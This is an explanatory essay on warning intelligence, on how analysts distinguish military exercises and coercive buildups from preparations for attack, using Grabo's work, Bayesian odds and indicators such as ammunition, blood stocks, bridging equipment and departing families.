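# Telling a military exercise from preparations for attack: the indicators, their record and their possible AI counterparts

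## Why an exercise and a coming attack look alike

Warning intelligence is the effort to establish whether a foreign state is preparing to attack, early enough for a government to respond. One persistent difficulty is that armies gather near borders to hold exercises, to frighten a neighbour or to invade. For days or weeks, an outside observer may see much the same things in each case, such as trains loaded with tanks, tents going up in fields and aircraft arriving at forward bases.

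Warning intelligence became a specialism in the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* traces it to the first crises of the Cold War, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when small groups of American analysts began listing what a state might do before starting a war. The North Korean attack of June 1950 then caught Washington largely by surprise, and within weeks the US agencies had a joint Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and lasted 25 years. Grabo, who had joined Army intelligence during the Second World War, was a senior researcher and writer for the committee throughout. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified handbook for other analysts, the first of its kind as far as she knew. A shortened public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002, and much of the vocabulary below comes from it.

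Official usage is looser than hers. Pellerin (2012), in *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, a US Defense Department news story, included insurgencies under "indications and warning". Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, complained that American agencies have used the word "warning" inconsistently, both over time and from one agency to another. Only the narrow sense, warning of military action by a state, matters for exercises.

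### What a large exercise involves

The US Army planned Defender-Europe 20, for example, as the largest exercise for American forces in Europe in 25 years, though the pandemic later cut it short. It began in motor pools in the United States. Units at Fort Hood, Fort Bliss and Fort Stewart would load vehicles and supplies onto trains bound for the ports, and about 20,000 pieces of equipment would cross the Atlantic, according to Stars and Stripes, the US forces' newspaper. Some 20,000 soldiers from the United States would join 9,000 already in Europe and 8,000 from 17 allied countries. The U.S. Army's *Defender exercise to deploy 20,000 Soldiers to project power in Europe* described the first of five phases as receiving a division-sized force in Europe, assembling it and moving it onward. Combat drills came only after these movements.

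Some exercises start with an alert and little or no notice. The U.S. Army article also describes an earlier emergency drill in which an armoured unit of more than 1,500 soldiers left Texas for Europe, drew equipment from army stocks there and travelled to Poland for live firing. Collecting the equipment and travelling to Poland took less than two days. Russia's no-notice drills, or snap exercises, have been far bigger. NATO (2017) cites reports that some involved about 150,000 troops. NATO also compared the troop numbers Moscow announced for its yearly strategic exercises with outside estimates, and the two could differ widely. For Kavkaz in 2008, Moscow announced 8,000 troops and the outside estimate was 40,000, but for Tsentr in 2011 both figures were 12,000.

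Supply and medical work are part of the training too. According to U.S. European Command's *US assets depart for DEFENDER 25 exercise alongside Allies and partners* (2025), that year's exercise was meant to test how quickly American troops could reach Europe and defend NATO's eastern flank. Halldale's *US Forces Train Across Europe in DEFENDER 25* reported that General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army in Europe, valued it as practice in logistics across a whole theatre of war. The U.S. Army's *Army expands casualty evacuation training with rail operations during SWORD 26* (2026) describes a drill in May 2026 in which American medics in Poland loaded simulated casualties onto a train.

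An exercise and an attack start with most of the same steps. Grabo observed that a state about to attack, whatever its doctrine, must at a minimum supply its troops for combat, move them or at least alert them, and issue the order. An exercise includes the alert, the movement and some of the supply. Outsiders can see these steps most easily, but nobody may see the order until it is too late.

The likeness is partly deliberate, since commanders want to rehearse the operation they may have to carry out. The US Air Force Reserve's 315th Airlift Wing described NATO's Steadfast Defender 2024, a months-long series of live exercises, as the first large-scale test of the alliance's newly approved defence plans. Petraitis, a retired Lithuanian major, argued that Russia has likewise used its Zapad ("West") exercises since 1999 to test a plan for war against a strong Western opponent, first in separate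 stages and in 2017 as a whole. *What actually happened during Zapad 2017* (Kofman, 2017) interpreted that year's exercise as a test of whether Russia could mobilize for general war. Norberg (2021) held that these exercises are about Russia's ability to fight wars, and complained that most Western commentary on Zapad 2017 covered its politics, some of the capabilities on show and the phases of its scenario but seldom if ever considered what it meant for that ability.

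An exercise already under way is, if anything, mildly reassuring. Grabo pointed out that troops and trucks committed to a training scenario are less ready for a real battle than they were before they deployed. It is harder to tell a drill from an invasion during the buildup, when both consist of forces arriving, and in the days after an exercise. Keir Giles, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that earlier Russian exercises on the scale of Zapad had left troops in position for operations immediately afterwards, against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Because of that history, commentators speculated in 2017 that Zapad was cover for another attack, but none followed.

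### Three explanations, and a decision that may not exist yet

A buildup may be an exercise, after which the troops go home, or preparation for an attack. It may also be a coercive buildup, which is a real deployment meant to extract concessions by threat, with no decision to attack.

Coercion is the hardest of these to classify, because a threat works only if the other side believes it. *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?* (Appleget, Kline and Wirtz, 2018) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that words are easy to say and that actions persuade when they carry some cost or risk. A leader who wants to frighten a neighbour therefore has good reason to make real preparations, and the more thorough they are, the more his bluff resembles an invasion.

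An exercise can also be a threat. Appleget and colleagues cite North Korea's threats against the United States during a US–South Korean exercise in 2015; Pyongyang apparently took the exercise as a credible threat. Kofman counted pressure on Washington among the purposes of Russia's Zapad exercise. NATO StratCom COE's *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, a study from a NATO-accredited research centre, treats the sudden readiness test of Russia's Northern Fleet in March 2015 as a case of coercion through the threat or use of force. NATO regarded the growing number of such tests as a breach of the spirit of the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states notify one another of large exercises. According to the study, the same manoeuvres also look different depending on whether the observer sees them as a bilateral matter between neighbours or as part of the conflict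 over Ukraine. The same activity can thus be both an exercise and a coercive buildup, and an analyst may have to judge how much of each is present.

Leaders may also not have made a final decision. They can order preparations now and choose later, or decide to attack unless they get what they want. Grabo's example of a conditional decision comes from her own country. In October 1962 the United States prepared to attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but did not because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. In her view, an observer who had concluded that Washington meant to attack would have been right, because it did intend to attack if there was no other acceptable outcome.

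That seems correct, but it means that when a buildup ends without fighting, outsiders can rarely tell whether it was a successful threat, a cancelled invasion or a bluff. It is then hard to say whether the analysts who warned of an attack were wrong.

### Indicators, baselines and intent

An indicator is an action that analysts expect from an adversary preparing to attack and have listed in advance to watch for. An indication is evidence that a listed action is happening. For example, the recall of reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists in a particular district received call-up papers on Tuesday is an indication. Grabo noted that non-specialists often confuse the two. Distinguishing them keeps people from mistaking a long list of possible actions for a list of actions that have already happened.

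Neither is much use without a baseline, the record of what a force normally does in peacetime and in its exercises. An analyst learns little from seeing a division in the field in September if it goes there every September, but has reason to look more closely if it is there in January.

Capability is what a force could do if its leaders gave the order, and intention is what they mean to do with it. An old military precept is that intelligence officers should estimate only capability. Grabo accepted this for commanders in the field. She blamed the near disaster in Korea in November 1950 on Allied leaders who presumed that China did not intend to intervene, and so did not prepare for an attack by an army that was plainly capable of one.

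She thought the precept useless to governments, which want to know what an adversary will do. She also doubted that capability was easier to judge than intention, since the Chinese force that gathered in Manchuria in 1950 was probably at least twice the size of most estimates at the time. She thought an extraordinary buildup was often the best single evidence of intent. To illustrate this, she asked her readers to imagine the German High Command in the spring of 1944 wondering whether anyone could really know what the Allied armies in Britain were for.

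Grabo admitted that the 1944 case is an easy one, and the two sides were already at war. In peacetime, a large exercise near a border gives a state some capability to attack whatever its leaders intend, so the number of troops is weaker evidence of intent than it looks. A state may also build up its forces out of fear. Grabo's rule of thumb here was that ground forces beyond any reasonable defensive need for the area probably have an offensive purpose.

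### Grabo's claim about real preparations

Grabo argued that because preparations for war are real, they will include activities "rarely if ever observed in peacetime". A drill rehearses part of a war plan, often on a small scale, with headquarters staffs working through moves that their divisions never make. She thought that a state almost never rehearses in full force everything it would do before committing its troops. She considered some steps nearly unique to war, such as laying mines in the sea approaches to a coast and assigning interpreters or prisoner-interrogation teams to front-line units. Such steps have a high likelihood ratio, meaning that they are much more probable if an attack is coming than if one is not.

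Calling up half a million reservists for extended duty, or moving major ground units hundreds of miles, takes money and labour out of the civilian economy. Grabo doubted that governments do this for show, because "there are cheaper ways to bluff".

Looking for steps that no drill requires is better for ruling out an exercise than for ruling out coercion. A coercive buildup also involves real preparations, and a leader who reasons as Schelling did might take exactly those steps to make a threat credible. Grabo conceded that great buildups occasionally end without an attack, but thought this very unlikely.

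Her evidence came from cases across her career, notably the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and she gave no count of the buildups that ended without an attack. When compiling indicator lists, she preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because only then could an analyst be sure that the preparations had been genuine. Such cases help show what armies do before wars, but reveal little about how often they do the same things without attacking. What is "rarely observed in peacetime" can also change, for example when an army starts practising the evacuation of its wounded by rail.

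### What each mistake costs

A defender who mistakes a coming attack for an exercise loses time to prepare. Grabo calls a warning strategic if it comes early enough for a government to take countermeasures, and perhaps to prevent the attack. Tactical warning comes when the attack has begun or is so close that the forces are already moving or can't be recalled. A defender who has explained away the buildup gets tactical warning at best, which leaves almost no time to move forces. The defender may also misread that warning because they have already decided that nothing is wrong.

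A country that mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack may mobilize on a large scale, which is expensive and disrupts and alarms the population. Grabo warned that a major military response might deter an adversary who was still undecided, but might also provoke a pre-emptive strike or start a series of moves and countermoves ending in a war that neither side wanted. Appleget and colleagues also warn that one side may mistake the other's exercise for a real attack, and refer to Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow took it.

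False alarms also make later warnings less credible, even if the alarms were justified when raised. In the first months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy to the head of German military intelligence, through the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, and Grabo judged that they were valid when issued. When the Germans did attack, on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had failed to alert their forces.

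How sure a government needs to be depends on what it proposes to do. Suppose that a precaution causes a loss of C and would prevent a loss of L if the attack came. It is worth taking when the probability of attack exceeds C divided by L, which can be very small when C is small. Grabo thought that the US Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if the chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor had been judged to be even 10 per cent in early December 1941. General mobilization has a far larger C, partly because mobilizing may itself bring on the attack.

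## What makes an indicator tell an attack from an exercise

A government deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know how likely an attack is, and its analysts have to estimate that from reports of trains, tents and field hospitals. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is a standard way to set out that reasoning. CIA researchers were trying it on warning problems by the late 1960s. Even without doing the arithmetic, an analyst can use the rule to see why blood stocks might be stronger evidence of a coming attack than a division of tanks.

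### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare two probabilities. If an analyst gives a buildup a 5 per cent chance of being an attack and a 95 per cent chance of being an exercise, the odds of attack are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When a new piece of evidence arrives, the rule is:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the analyst's odds of an attack before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if one is not. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. Suppose an analyst thinks such a deployment is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and prior odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, a probability of just under 10 per cent.

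Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, liked how the rule changes the question. Analysts ask how likely the evidence would be if war were coming and how likely it would be if war weren't coming, instead of asking directly whether there will be a war. People who disagree about whether there will be a war may still agree on those two likelihoods.

How often an indicator appears without an attack matters as much as how often it appears before one. If troops mass before 95 attacks in 100 but also in 60 exercises in 100, the ratio is only about 1.6. A preparation that armies make before just 30 attacks in 100, but in only one exercise in 100, has a ratio of 30. An indicator can therefore discriminate well even if many attackers never show it. Grabo made the same point when she told analysts to ask how rare a preparation was and how often it had occurred in peacetime, "including crises which did not lead to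 conflict".

People seem to revise their odds too little when they receive new evidence. *Theorem for Prediction*, an earlier article by Zlotnick, describes an experiment that compared the odds college students gave after each draw of a poker chip with the odds from Bayes' theorem. According to Grabo, when people in university experiments had received several pieces of positive evidence, they usually reached higher probabilities with the theorem than by intuition.

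Analysts need to apply the rule carefully to events that may influence the adversary. In 1962 President Kennedy repeatedly warned against putting strategic missiles in Cuba, presumably hoping to make it less likely. An analyst who used the rule mechanically might instead raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that a president is more likely to give such warnings when missiles are on the way. Zlotnick, who discusses this case, advised analysts to estimate directly how such events change the odds. Most military indicators avoid this problem because they are actions the adversary takes as a result of its own plans.

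### Why drills leave some preparations out

Planners of an exercise can carry out a step for real, imitate it with less effort or leave it out. They have reason to do it for real only when the extra training is worth the extra trouble. A preparation is more trouble if it is expensive, does not last or cannot be undone, so each of these traits makes it less likely in an exercise.

The simplest factor is how much a step costs. Filling a forward depot with a month's supply of shells costs far more than filling it with two days' supply and probably teaches the storekeepers little more, so an army that is only exercising has less reason to do it. But expensive steps are common in exercises when they are what the army wants to practise. The planners of Defender-Europe 20 accepted the expense of an Atlantic crossing because the crossing was a large part of the training. The burden of a step also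 varies between countries. Grabo noted that a small mobilization may have almost no immediate effect on civilians in a country as rich as the United States, whereas in a poorer one the army may have to take trucks from civilian work. An analyst therefore can't apply one army's likelihood ratio to another without checking how burdensome the step is for each.

A perishable preparation is one that an army must use soon or waste. Donated blood is an obvious example, since it keeps for weeks at most in ordinary refrigeration. Most of a large stock of real blood would go to waste in an exercise, because planners don't expect mass casualties and medics can practise moving and labelling blood with dummy bags. Ammunition is different, since an army can leave shells in a forward depot for years after an exercise ends.

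Perishable preparations also give some indication of when an attack might come. An attacker has reason to leave them until late, so their absence two months before a suspected invasion means little. If they appear, whoever ordered them probably thought the army might need them within their useful life, and repeated deliveries are stronger evidence than one. Some preparations that don't spoil also have a time limit. Grabo's example is a country whose law lets the army recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime. If the army keeps them longer, the government may have issued secret wartime decrees.

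Irreversible steps matter because troops are supposed to go home after an exercise, so its planner will avoid anything that he can't undo, or can undo only slowly and at some risk. If he lays sea mines, for example, somebody has to sweep them before merchant ships can safely use the water again. If he switches on a command network that the army has been saving for wartime, foreign listeners may record it, and the state can't make secret again what they have learned.

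Few preparations are strictly irreversible, and some that look serious are quite easy to reverse. Grabo mentions a report that in May 1968, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet army issued one regiment its basic load of ammunition and then took it back.

These properties help only if the preparation is useful for fighting. A military parade is expensive, but an invader doesn't need one, so a parade is as likely without an attack as with one. The analyst wants a preparation that an invading army needs badly and that an army on exercise would rather avoid.

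### Whether a serious bluffer would pay as well

Political scientists have studied acts that require sacrifice mainly as a way to make threats believable. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A state can easily send a signal, such as a speech about peaceful intentions, whether or not it means it. An index is evidence of how a state will behave that, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, is too burdensome or too integral to the state's basic make-up to fake. An army's stock of fuel at the front looks more like an index, though Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices.

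But whether preparations are "too costly to fake" depends on what the faker hopes to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader values a concession at 100 and thinks that preparations costing 10 would raise his chance of getting it from 20 to 50 per cent. He expects to gain 30, so he makes the preparations even if he does not intend to attack. A leader who values the concession at only 20 expects to gain 6 and does not make them. An army that only wants to train gains nothing by frightening anyone. The cost therefore rules out exercises and half-hearted threats, but does not distinguish attackers from serious bluffers.

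Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, Fearon's term for what a leader suffers at home if he fails to carry out his threat. A public promise to act by a certain date might tie a leader's hands in this way.

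Money already spent on mobilization is gone whether or not the leader attacks, so the spending is evidence that he cares about the dispute but doesn't by itself give him a reason to attack. Tied hands are evidence of what he will do if the other side refuses his demands, because they make backing down more painful. Even a leader whose hands are tied may be content to take a concession and send the troops home.

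Mobilization also makes an army readier to fight. The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* argues that the common view of mobilization as an inefficient signal compared with tied hands ignores this increase in preparedness. In its game-theoretic model, mobilization is partly a hedge in case deterrence fails. Someone using a threat to gain a concession has much the same reason to hedge. The target may refuse or strike first, and a coercer who has massed 100,000 men without medical supplies would then be in trouble. He might therefore bring up blood supplies even if he doesn't care whether anyone notices.

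Costly acts can also persuade their audience. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek ran experiments on sunk costs, tied hands and two other kinds of costly signal, and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high. If high costs make a signal more credible, a state that is bluffing has a reason to incur them too.

Grabo is right that there are cheaper ways to bluff, but a cheaper bluff is also less likely to work. Her argument is a strong reason to rule out an idle threat, but it is much weaker when a leader badly wants something and is unsure whether he will have to fight for it.

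Whether a preparation is perishable or irreversible probably distinguishes attackers from coercers better than its cost does. A coercer willing to wait for months would have to keep replacing perishable stocks, so he may put off acquiring them until the other side has refused. He also has reason to avoid steps he can't undo, because he is offering to stand down in return for a concession. Secrecy is another clue, because a preparation that nobody else knows about can't frighten anyone. An analyst who discovers one has to explain it as a hedge or as preparation for an attack. None of these differences is large enough to be conclusive, particularly if the leader hasn't decided whether to attack.

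### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst sees troops massing near a border and then learns that blood stocks have arrived. For each of three possible explanations, she gives the two sightings the following probabilities.

| | Attack | Coercive buildup | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops mass near the border | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Blood stocks arrive, given massing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
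| Both | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.024 |

Suppose first that she has not thought of coercion and starts with a 5 per cent chance of attack and a 95 per cent chance of an exercise. Massing has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6, and alone raises the probability of attack only to about 8 per cent. Blood has a ratio of 0.80 divided by 0.04, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by both ratios gives odds of about 1.67 to 1, or a probability of attack of about 62 per cent, with nearly all of the increase due to the blood.

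Now suppose she remembers that the buildup could be coercive, and starts with 5 per cent for attack, 20 per cent for coercion and 75 per cent for an exercise. With three explanations, it is easier to multiply each prior by the figure in the bottom row, which gives 0.038 for attack, 0.072 for coercion and 0.018 for an exercise. These add up to 0.128, and dividing each by that total gives about 30 per cent for attack, 56 per cent for coercion and 14 per cent for an exercise.

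Both versions use the same evidence and the same starting probability of attack. Adding coercion halved the final probability because blood, though good evidence against an exercise, is only twice as likely before an attack as in a coercive buildup. Even ruling out an exercise completely would raise the probability of attack only from 30 to about 35 per cent.

Zlotnick described the same trap in words. The hypothesis "no invasion" covers both a quiet border and severe pressure just short of war. By the time troops move, warnings and propaganda have usually made a quiet border hard to believe. The analyst then compares invasion with severe pressure, finds troop movements about equally likely under both, and hardly changes her odds. Zlotnick wrote that experienced analysts remember with regret evidence that was ambiguous at the time but looked telling afterwards.

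A 30 per cent chance of attack is easily enough to justify a modest precaution. A government that considered only the most likely explanation, coercion, might do nothing even though the chance of attack had risen sixfold.

If the analyst sees troops massing and has established that there are no blood supplies with them, the probability of attack falls to about 2 per cent, whether or not she includes coercion as a possible explanation.

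These results depend on the invented 0.04 probability that an army brings real blood to an exercise. If armies began doing so in one exercise in five, that probability would rise to 0.20 and the likelihood ratio for attack over exercise would fall from 20 to 4. In the version with two explanations, the probability of attack given both massing and blood would then be 25 per cent instead of 62. The priors matter just as much, and an analyst would want to take them from the record of past buildups where possible.

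### Necessary and sufficient preparations

A preparation is necessary if no attack can happen without it, so its absence rules an attack out. It is sufficient if it never happens without an attack, so seeing it would show that an attack is coming. Moving troops into range is close to necessary for a ground invasion but far from sufficient, because exercises and threats involve it too. Mining a harbour might be close to sufficient, but many invasions don't need it.

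Many of the steps an army must take before it attacks are also part of an exercise, so an analyst who ticks off nine out of ten on a list of them may have learned very little about which one is under way. Grabo wrote that merely ticking off items on a list had never produced warning and never would.

She also objected to the casual claim that all indicators are ambiguous. Unambiguous preparations, in her view, include full national mobilization, the formation of wartime commands and the release of nuclear weapons to a commander's authority. But she thought the only wholly reliable indication of an intention to attack was immediate access to the decision or the order itself, because leaders can always change their minds after making every preparation. On this account, an army can be unambiguously ready for war without war being certain, and a coercer exploits the same gap between readiness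 and war.

Whether a preparation is necessary depends on the war the attacker expects. Grabo noted that the extent of logistic preparation varies with the type and scale of the operation, its likely length and the resistance the attacker anticipates. A state that expects its neighbour to surrender in two days may bring little blood for transfusions. The lack of blood would then be evidence against a long war but not against a short one. In the worked example, one attacker in five goes ahead without blood supplies.

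Absence is also hard to establish. Grabo distinguished a true negative indication, meaning an expected step that has not happened, from a lack of information. Suppose the analyst's sources would notice blood stocks only half the time when they were present. If she sees none, the probability of attack is just under 5 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent from massing alone and 2 per cent if she knew there were none. "We have no evidence of blood stocks" therefore means little unless the reader knows how likely the search was to find them.

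### Indications with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios can quickly produce near certainty, often wrongly. Suppose the analyst in the example also sees field hospitals going up, which on their own would have a likelihood ratio of 10 for attack over exercise. Multiplying again raises the probability of attack from 62 to 94 per cent. But one order from the army's medical directorate may send out both the blood and the hospitals. In that case, once the blood has arrived, the hospitals are almost certain to follow, whether the army is preparing to attack or rehearsing casualty care. If they follow with probability 0.95 before an attack and 0.90 in an exercise, they raise the probability of attack only to about 64 per cent.

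The correct figure is always the probability of the new evidence given both the explanation and everything already seen. That is why the table gives the probability of blood "given massing". An analyst may use the probability given the explanation alone only when the items are conditionally independent, meaning that if she knew which explanation was true, seeing one item would not change how likely she thought the other.

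Items can be related and still be conditionally independent. Grabo stressed that a major national decision leads to many actions in different fields. If the decision is to attack, that connection is what makes the actions worth watching. But the items are not conditionally independent if they share a narrower cause that could also operate without an attack, such as an order to test the medical service or a general alert. Similarly, two newspaper stories that rely on the same official amount to one report.

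Dividing an explanation into narrower ones sometimes helps. "Exercise" might become "ordinary exercise" and "exercise with a large medical component", and blood supplies and hospitals would both be likely in the second. Zlotnick observed that intelligence analysts tend to do something like this anyway, adopting a new hypothesis when the old wording no longer fits. But somebody then has to estimate more priors.

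The CIA tested the whole procedure during a real crisis in September 1969, when several intelligence officers thought that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk describes the trial in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. Six senior analysts from different offices gave starting probabilities that ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they listed the events that had influenced them and estimated how likely each event would have been with and without a coming war. The organizers merged the lists to avoid counting anything twice. In Fisk's example, if one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of likely American reactions and another listed a war-related contact between Soviet and American officials, the organizers would treat these as the same event and count it once. Fisk admitted that overlaps were sometimes hard to remove.

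No attack came, and for five of the six analysts the rule had always given a lower probability than their own intuition. That is weak support for the rule, since any method that lowered the probabilities would have looked better in a month when nothing happened. Fisk did not claim that the trial proved the rule better at forecasting. Grabo was doubtful too. A retrospective exercise had applied the rule to the evidence of mid-November 1950 and found odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene in Korea on a large scale. She thought the best-informed warning analysts would have given higher odds at the time, perhaps 5 to 1. She also repeated the objection that an analyst who dislikes the answer will adjust his ratios until it feels right.

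Both of them saw more value in making analysts set out their reasons item by item. Before the trial, according to Fisk, analysts would accuse one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. Once they wrote down their estimates, the disagreements were easy to find. One analyst had treated Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking that month as irrelevant, while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

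## The main indicators: ammunition, blood, bridges, families, leave and supply

To estimate a likelihood ratio for a preparation, an analyst has to know how much of it an army needs for war and how much it uses in a drill. Some supplies have published figures. Army planning manuals give the weight of ammunition and fuel to allow per soldier per day of combat, and medical rules limit how long blood can be stored. For cancelled leave or departing families, an analyst has little to rely on except past crises and common sense.

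### Live ammunition

An army uses far more ammunition when it starts to fight. The U.S. War Department's *Handbook on German Military Forces* (1945) gives the total supplies that German divisions used in Russia in 1941. An infantry division needed 80 tons on an inactive day and about 1,100 on a day of heavy fighting, while an armoured division needed about 30 tons and 700 tons. Ammunition was by far the most important variable in these totals.

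An exercise needs much less ammunition than an attack. The U.S. Army's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1987), a planning guide for headquarters staffs, limits peacetime demand for ammunition to training, war reserves and the upkeep of each unit's basic load. The basic load is the ammunition a unit must always have on hand so that it can start fighting before fresh supplies arrive. In an army with such a rule, live rounds in a unit's own store are weak evidence that it is preparing to attack. The evidence is stronger if crews load the rounds into their tanks, or if stocks near the front grow well beyond what the exercise could fire.

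Ammunition is too heavy to move easily in secret. By the manual's figures, a complete 155-millimetre artillery round weighs 135.7 pounds, so 10,000 of them weigh about 616 tonnes. Satellites can photograph the trains and the new stacks, but a photograph seldom shows whether a crate holds live or practice rounds. To find out, an analyst usually needs an intercepted message or somebody on the spot. Depots far from the front are also worth watching. Grabo thought that if several reserve depots suddenly emptied, reserve or under-strength units were probably drawing equipment from them.

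Keeping live rounds in vehicles for long is harder than maintaining a forward ammunition depot, because the crews have to work beside explosives and a commander has reason to unload the rounds if nothing happens.

Ammunition stocks can grow for innocent reasons. The army may be holding a live-firing exercise, replacing old shells or moving a depot. The U.S. Army manual allows extra peacetime stocks in a region for contingency plans. A state that fears invasion also wants shells near its border. If an army moves forward far more ammunition than it could fire in training, that is good evidence against an exercise, but weaker evidence that the army means to attack.

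### Blood, field hospitals and doctors

Grabo thought medical support might differ more between war and peace than any other branch of supply. An army in combat needs far more drugs, and different ones, as well as more doctors, field hospitals and ways to evacuate the wounded. She expected this increase even in armies that had not traditionally put a high value on saving wounded enlisted men. She reported that some analysts felt their colleagues had paid too little attention to medical preparations.

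Combat can require a large amount of blood, whereas a drill requires none because its casualties are simulated. The Armed Services Blood Program (2013), which supplies the US forces, estimates that a single trauma victim may need 40 units or more. The U.S. Army manual uses loss rates from the Second World War to estimate that an armoured division of 18,057 soldiers would have about 722 battle losses in 15 days of combat, including the dead, the missing and the captured. If 500 of these were wounded and one in ten of the wounded needed 40 units, the division would use 2,000 units in about two weeks.

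The American Red Cross' *Blood Components* gives refrigerated whole blood a shelf life of 21 or 35 days, depending on the preservative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets shelf-life limits for whole blood and for the components that blood banks separate from it. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, lists them as follows.

| Product | Storage temperature | Maximum storage |
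|---|---|---|
| Whole blood | 1 to 6 °C | 21 or 35 days |
| Red cells | 1 to 6 °C | 21 to 42 days, depending on the solution |
| Red cells, frozen | −65 °C or colder | 10 years |
| Red cells, after thawing and washing | 1 to 6 °C | 24 hours, or 14 days in a closed system with an additive |
| Platelets | 20 to 24 °C | 5 days |

The rule, as copied on FindLaw, allows a different period if the instructions for an FDA-approved storage system set one. Other countries have their own limits.

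These limits make a large refrigerated stock hard to sustain. To keep 2,000 units of red cells that last 42 days, an army must replace about 48 units every day. Donors to the Armed Services Blood Program can give every 57 days, so the army would need about 2,700 regular donors, and more in practice because testing and transport use up some of the 42 days. Platelets are even harder to sustain because an army that wants them at the front has to deliver a new supply at least every five days. A delivery of platelets is therefore better evidence about the coming week than a delivery of red cells.

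Frozen red cells are an exception, since an army can keep them for years whatever it is planning. Thawing them is the telling step, because they then last two weeks at most. Some armies also store less blood and draw it fresh from their own soldiers when they need it. An analyst who finds no blood stocks has to consider whether the army has frozen cells or plans to draw fresh blood before treating the absence as reassuring.

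Outsiders may hear of a blood drive from donors or hospital staff, and patients notice when the army calls up their doctor. Grabo also listed drug shortages in civilian hospitals and heavy purchases of drugs abroad. North Vietnam made such purchases, with Chinese help, early in the American involvement in Vietnam. The type of drug can indicate where an army is going, since one that buys a lot of anti-malarials is probably preparing to enter a region with malaria.

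Hospital tents show up in satellite photographs, but it is harder to see whether the hospital could treat anyone. One clue is whether it has enough water for patients. According to the U.S. Army manual, a 200-bed combat support hospital needs 17,700 gallons a day for medical purposes alone. Tents put up for practice don't need a supply on that scale.

Of the physical supplies in this section, repeated deliveries of perishable blood to the front are probably the hardest to explain as a drill, because an exercise seldom needs fresh blood week after week. An earthquake or an epidemic could explain a blood drive, extra hospitals and missing doctors all at once, but a disaster is usually public knowledge. An army may also set up real hospitals to test its medical service.

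### Bridging and road-repair equipment

An invader has to expect the defender to destroy bridges and bomb the roads and railways behind the front, so he needs equipment for crossing rivers and materials to repair his own supply routes. Grabo thought that large quantities of mobile bridging equipment probably pointed to major river crossings, which gives the defender some idea of where an attack would come. Similarly, landing craft suggest an attack by sea, and transport aircraft that stop their normal flights and gather near airborne troops suggest a parachute assault.

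Stores for repairing supply routes are better evidence against an exercise than pontoons on a riverbank. Armies practise crossing rivers in peacetime, so pontoons are fairly ordinary during an exercise. The engineers need only enough for the crossing and can remove the bridge afterwards. They have much less use for spare rails, sleepers, bulldozers and bridge sections at intervals along the supply routes, because the routes won't be bombed during an exercise. Grabo believed that states rarely if ever build up such emergency stores when they expect a long peace.

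Bridging trucks and pontoons are large and distinctive, so both satellites and people who live by the river can see them. Road works are just as visible. North Vietnam built bypasses and extra bridges at bottlenecks, and cut new roads through Laos for trucks going south. Grabo found that, with few exceptions, major new supply projects of this kind were reliable signs of coming operations.

Steel bridges do not spoil, so an army can leave them near a border for months. The main drawback is that engineers elsewhere have to do without them. Floods and ordinary road-building can explain some of the equipment. A state that expects to be bombed also has reason to stock repair materials, and Grabo made an exception for cases where the other side was clearly about to attack.

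A report of "construction materials" is much vaguer. The U.S. Army manual allows 8.5 pounds of them per soldier per day, 4 for barriers and fortifications and 4.5 for building bases in the rear. An army digging in would need plenty of barrier and fortification materials, so the analyst has to find out whether the trains are carrying barbed wire or bridge sections.

### Families and diplomats

An army preparing to attack has reasons to move its soldiers' families away from the front, though it can attack without doing so. The families may be in danger if the enemy retaliates, and soldiers who are worried about them are less reliable. The U.S. Army manual reports that in 1987 more than half of the active force and over 80 per cent of officers were married, and warns that anxiety about families could reduce a unit's strength through absence and desertion. Long exercises also cause stress, but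 planners have no reason to send families away for an exercise unless they are practising the evacuation itself.

Such departures are hard to hide because teachers, landlords and airlines notice when hundreds of families leave a garrison town. Governments often announce the withdrawal of diplomats, and the host country can see an embassy closing even when they don't.

The significance of a withdrawal depends largely on who is leaving. If the suspected attacker brings its own diplomats home from the neighbour's capital, it may be protecting them from arrest or from its own bombs. If a third country withdraws its diplomats, this mainly shows that its government takes the danger seriously. That government may be relying on the same satellite photographs that the analyst has already taken into account, in which case its decision adds little evidence.

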